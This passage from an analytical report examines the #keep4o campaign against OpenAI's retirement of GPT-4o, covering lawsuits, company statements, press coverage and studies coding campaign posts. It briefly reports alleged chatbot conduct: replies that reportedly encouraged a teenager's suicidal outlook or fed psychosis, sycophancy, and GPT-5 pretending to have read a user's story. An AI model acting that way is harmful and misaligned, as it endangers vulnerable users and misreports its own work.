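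Even if the plaintiffs win every case, their cases will reveal little about the typical companion user, because people for whom things went well don't sue. Many of the plaintiffs weren't using ChatGPT as a companion. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of them, describes three of the suits filed in October. One plaintiff, Mariah Hill, longed to communicate with a loved one who had died. Another, Garrett Works, wanted an authoritative source of information. Both say they developed psychosis.

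The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to the complaint, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and persuaded him that life was suffering. He began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, six weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the replies he received then almost certainly came from a newer model. If the allegations are accurate, the danger continued after GPT-4o's retirement, which would weaken the case for singling out that model but would not ease concerns about chatbots in general.

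### What OpenAI said about the attachment

Sam Altman seemed taken aback by the reaction to the first withdrawal. In an August 2025 post quoted by Platformer, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models "that users depended on in their workflows", but he was more ambivalent about companionship. He wrote that many people used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, which could be "really good" but also made him uneasy. Fast Company reports that he worried about users who feel better after each conversation while being "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being".

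This worry is hard to settle. Testimonials can't rule it out, because someone in that position would sincerely report that the chatbot helped. But a critic could dismiss any contented user on the same grounds. Altman added that well-being meant "however they define it", which at least suggests a test. Researchers could ask people what they want from their lives, then check a year or two later whether those who kept a companion had moved closer to it.

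OpenAI treated less attachment as progress in its official statements. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" (quoted in Wu) among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The company uses "emotional reliance" to mean unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support. OpenAI made this one of three priorities for sensitive conversations in a later update to GPT-5, alongside psychosis or mania and suicide or self-harm, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

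OpenAI also tested for unhealthy dependence or attachment, using a language model to grade whether replies to difficult conversations broke its rules. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time and the earlier GPT-5 only 50%. The lower score is unflattering because OpenAI had just presented the earlier GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that the test cases were deliberately hard, so the score doesn't mean that half of all emotional conversations went wrong. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4o, and the test measures the model's replies rather than their effect on users. A user could receive only compliant replies and remain just as dependent, or stop using ChatGPT and become lonelier.

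By autumn 2025, Altman was speaking more bluntly about GPT-4o. In a late October livestream swamped with questions about the model, he called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was also causing some users harm they didn't want. He promised that paying adults would keep it for now. On 6 November, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as people have good reason to want. Roon later deleted the post, which Wu reproduces. Its technical claim was close to what Altman had said about a week earlier, but Altman had also acknowledged that people loved the model. Users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend saw an OpenAI employee hoping that friend would die.

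The critics' last argument was that attachment made a flawed model hard to withdraw. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* attributes OpenAI's August decision to restore GPT-4o to the backlash, and OpenAI doesn't disagree. The company then kept the model for six months, during which its chief executive said that it was harming some users. Low usage was one reason for the eventual retirement, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

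It is less clear that dependence caused the backlash. Some of the angriest complaints in August came from people whose work had been disrupted, and OpenAI itself said that the subscribers it listened to needed more time to move "key use cases, like creative ideation", and also preferred the model's warmth. A company can also restore a popular product simply because its customers are cancelling. The attachment probably delayed GPT-4o's retirement but didn't prevent it.

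### Sympathy and ridicule in the press

Journalists who interviewed companion users tended to write about them with sympathy. Users who spoke to The Guardian emphasised how much their companions had improved their lives, and one said of a companion, "She completely changed the trajectory of my life". They also acknowledged that a companion can be harmful, mainly when people forget that it is technology. The article quotes Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, who agreed that OpenAI had failed to consider emotionally reliant users when it developed the new model.

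Other coverage treated the reaction itself as a warning. TechCrunch argued in February 2026 that the backlash showed how dangerous AI companions can be. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI had to choose between letting users get "hooked" on sycophantic models and cutting them off at the risk of an exodus. The strength of the reaction shows that a company's decision can hurt people badly, which is a real danger of companions, but not that the companions were bad for them beforehand. People would also be distraught at losing something that had done them good, so their grief alone isn't enough to tell whether the critics or the users are right. Some users called the alarm a moral panic like the one over violent video games. The comparison is too simple, since OpenAI itself has admitted to some of the model's failings.

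Gizmodo both mocked and defended the same people in one article. It opened by saying that OpenAI had "ruined Valentine's Day for the saddest people you know" and ended by suggesting that they find a date with "a fleshy body". But it also said that the grief was real to those who felt it and accused OpenAI of exploiting vulnerable people.

Some of the jokes came from the industry. In TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*, a user called Mimi described a developer who had posted a tongue-in-cheek invitation to GPT-4o's "funeral" on X. People who were already grieving saw it as confirmation that nobody took them seriously. Such ridicule may also undermine the critics' aim of getting companion users to rely more on friends and therapists. Someone who expects to be laughed at has a good reason not to tell a friend or therapist about a companion like Rui, and to talk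 instead to a chatbot that won't laugh.

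## How much of the campaign was about attachment

Many campaigners disliked being described as in love with a chatbot. They said they were protesting about choice, advance notice, broken promises and work, and that talk of attachment gave OpenAI an excuse to ignore them. Researchers have since counted what people wrote about under the hashtag, and the results support the campaigners' account much more strongly on choice and accountability than on work. Many of the people who objected to the stigma also said in their posts that they were attached to GPT-4o.

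### The campaigners' own account

The demands in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, did not depend on anyone having loved the model. Campaigners demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o in ChatGPT, release text-only weights for it and for GPT-4.1, and apologise for deceiving and mocking its users. They also asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate, and threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse on 13 February.

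The campaigners' complaint about promises is strong. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got fifteen days. According to the release, Altman also said in the October livestream that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o, and answered "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. A subscriber who renewed because of those statements has a grievance, whatever they used the model for. The campaigners also accused OpenAI of planning the removal all along to protect its holiday revenue. Their evidence is mostly the order of events, but OpenAI could have had no plans in October and made some by January.

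The campaigners called the label "unhealthy attachment" a "harmful stigmatization" of a tool that many disabled people relied on. They argued that OpenAI had invited affection with its "her" marketing and was now treating the result as a mental health problem. As an example, they said an OpenAI employee had run a subscriber's criticism of the product through ChatGPT and posted its assessment that the subscriber was "frustrated, dismissive, and resentful".

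The campaigners acknowledged the attachment. They wrote of users' "bereavement" and of people filming themselves in tears, and they cited Lai's study as proof of a "neurological" reaction comparable to human loss, although Lai studied posts, not brain activity. So the #keep4o movement argued both that the bond was legitimate and that the complaints were valid regardless of it.

Other supporters argued for keeping GPT-4o without mentioning companionship. In the petition *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, Xing Ying proposed an international fund of $500 million to $1 billion a year to preserve important models, and insisted that this was "not a protest against new models". The petition had 1,233 signatures, while one that simply asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in the app had more than 20,000, according to IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*.

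The case also reached the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to a second-hand account in *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum. The post describes a written submission arguing that AI policy undervalues first-hand accounts from people without credentials or institutional backing. The writer mixes this with their own plea to keep Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is hard to tell how much else in the post came from the submission.

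Some users made quite specific complaints about work. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, paraphrases a user who valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and said that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story it clearly hadn't. This user was assessing a loss of capability, which doesn't fit Keeman and Keeman's interpretation of #Keep4o as grief over an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Other cases mix attachment and work, because a model's warmth can be part of the work for someone writing dialogue, for example. A user whom Willison quotes said the differences in GPT-5 affected "my ability to work and create", and Willison replied that he wouldn't know how to test emotional nuance.

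### Attachment and work in August 2025

Lai collected the 1,482 public English posts that 381 accounts made on X with #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and marked it for ten kinds of dependence on GPT-4o. They found relational attachment, or valuing the model as a companion, in 27% of posts (402). Instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model for work, study or creative tasks, appeared in 13% (192), and both appeared in 6.3% (93).

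These are percentages of posts, and a few people wrote many of them. The ten busiest accounts wrote 416 posts (28.1% of the total), including 79 from one account, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. If those ten wrote mainly about their companions, or hardly ever did, the percentages for the other 371 accounts could be noticeably different.

The two groups also don't add up to Lai's total for coded posts. Together they contain 501 posts, counting the 93 in both only once, but 611 posts received at least one code. The most likely explanation is the code "reverse tool perception", for posts whose writers treated GPT-4o as more than a tool and expected it to understand them. The codebook lists this code under relationships, but the coders gave it to 489 posts, more than the whole relational group contains, so Lai can't have counted all of them as relational. If the missing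 110 posts belong in the relational group, its share rises from 27% to at least 34.5%.

IANS, summarising a Wired report, says that over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. These figures match two individual codes in Lai's appendix, at 33.0% and 22.5%. The codes overlap, so their percentages can't be added together, and neither is Lai's overall figure for attachment.

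Only a minority of the 192 posts in the instrumental group were about work. The codebook lists four codes as instrumental. The coders applied the productivity code to 55 posts, "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, confident or understood, to 143, and a third code to one. The fourth, for parasocial bonds (one-sided emotional ties), applied to 325 posts, too many to fit in the group. So at least 136 of the 192 posts must be there because the writer felt valued, confident or understood. Some people did lose a working tool, including one who called the removal "a huge blow to business", but by this count few of the campaign's posts were about that.

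The count doesn't show whether the campaign was about choice, because none of the ten codes covers lost choice, short notice or broken promises. A post that said only "I paid to pick my model" might receive no code, and 871 posts received none.

### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai examined choice separately, using lists of words and phrases. Lai used one list to find complaints about lost choice, with terms ranging from the mild "suddenly changed" to the strong "forced". Others were for finding the language of rights, such as "consent" and "democracy", and of grief, such as "goodbye" and "soul".

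Of the posts that complained about lost choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The language of grief was also more common in these posts (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights, rather than simply making people grieve more. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* explained this finding accurately, though its headline was about "real mourning".

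The sharpest result comes from posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced". Of these, 51.6% also used the language of rights, but that is only 16 of 31 posts. The word lists may also have created part of the effect. "Removed without consent" is on the list of strong phrases and "consent" is on the rights list, so a single phrase could apparently count as both. Lai calls the result suggestive. The #keep4o movement presented it as proof that the protest was "mathematically predictable", and said that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data can't show that, because everyone in the sample was already posting under the hashtag.

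The word list for lost choice missed most of the relevant posts. When Lai compared it with the two coders' reading of the posts, the coders agreed with 84.3% of its flags, but it had flagged only 10.5% of the posts in which they saw a loss of choice. These figures imply that the coders found such a complaint in about 665 posts, or 45% of the sample. Excluding mild complaints about sudden change leaves about 340, or 23%.

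This is the best evidence in the August data for the campaigners' position. On the broad definition, lost choice came up more often than attachment, which Lai reports at 27%, and on the narrow one it came up nearly as often. This evidence also weakens the comparison between 27.7% and 14.9%, because "the rest" included nearly 600 posts whose writers complained about choice in words that weren't on the list.

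### Japanese and English posts

Attachment may have been more prominent in other languages than in English. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, found by searching for terms such as "4o". Over 90% came from X. Naito and GPT-5 independently sorted each post into one of six categories, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. Attachment was the main category for 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

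A gap of forty points is too large to explain by chance in a sample of this size, but the sample may not be typical. Naito considered 150 posts enough because new themes had stopped appearing after about 120. That is a sensible test of whether a list of themes is complete, but it doesn't make the proportions reliable. Naito also put ambiguous posts in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, which probably raised the figures for attachment in both languages.

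Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to define themselves through their relationships, while English speakers turned more to protest, irony and jokes. But the study didn't measure how users define themselves, and Japanese companion users may just have been quicker to post than other Japanese users. Whatever the cause, Lai's English-language figures can't safely be applied to the campaign worldwide.

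### Reasons and demands over eight months

Wu covered far more of the campaign, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to code the posts. It classified 57,419 as clear enough to interpret, then labeled each with up to two reasons the writer gave for keeping GPT-4o and, separately, with what the writer wanted done.

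The most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was "trust and relational continuity", which includes companionship, emotional support and grief at losing an established bond. It appears in 8,403 posts, which is 36.7% of the posts that gave any reason and 14.6% of all the posts that could be interpreted. Attachment was therefore the campaign's leading reason, although most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. About six in seven of the interpretable posts did not argue from attachment, but most of those gave no reason at all, as did 60% of interpretable posts overall.

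In a different grouping, attachment, GPT-4o's conversational style and its personal support make up 48.3% of all the reasons coded, while users' rights, wider public value and the lack of an adequate replacement make up 50.7%. Wu's data fit a campaign about a valued relationship and a campaign about unfair treatment almost equally well.

As in Lai's sample, the figures give less support to the idea that the campaign was about work. Only 11.4% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned personal support or a history of collaboration, a category that includes health and daily life as well as work and study. Of those posts, 62.7% also gave the relational reason. Arguments from rights appeared alone more often, in about a third of the posts that made them.

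People's demands seem closer to how the campaigners themselves described the campaign. Among the 27,560 posts containing a demand, the most common demand was for accountability, such as an explanation, an apology or proper disclosure. The table shows the main demands and how often the same posts cited attachment or users' rights as a reason.

| Demand | Share of posts making a demand | Also cited attachment | Also cited users' rights |
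|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| Restored or continued access | 42.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| An end to rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour | 20.8% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Users' control over which model they use | 19.8% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| An end to stigma | 12.9% | 38.1% | 15.6% |
| Fair notice and replacement | 11.6% | 7.4% | 43.9% |

People who wanted GPT-4o back cited attachment and rights equally often. Those who wanted OpenAI to account for itself seldom mentioned attachment, but it was the most common reason among those who objected to stigma. Wu counted a post as objecting to stigma if its writer rejected, for example, descriptions of users as addicted or delusional, or of the campaign as the work of fake accounts. Some of these people may have meant that they weren't attached, but more than a third defended the attachment in the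 same post.

The order of the top two demands is uncertain. Paying users had GPT-4o for about six of the eight months, which gave them less reason to ask for access. Wu also searched again for posts that the first round of coding might have missed, but only in some categories, which could have raised those categories relative to the others. Wu has tested the coding of reasons on 200 posts, comparing five language models with one human coder. For the relational reason, the human's agreement with the majority of the models was a respectable 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands, so the top demand's four-point lead could disappear.

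Even perfect coding would capture only the reasons people gave in public. Someone who had seen an OpenAI employee joke about GPT-4o's funeral might write about consumer rights instead of their companion. Someone angry about the short notice might borrow the language of mourning because others under the hashtag were using it. Researchers would have to interview the people who wrote the posts to find out how often either happened.
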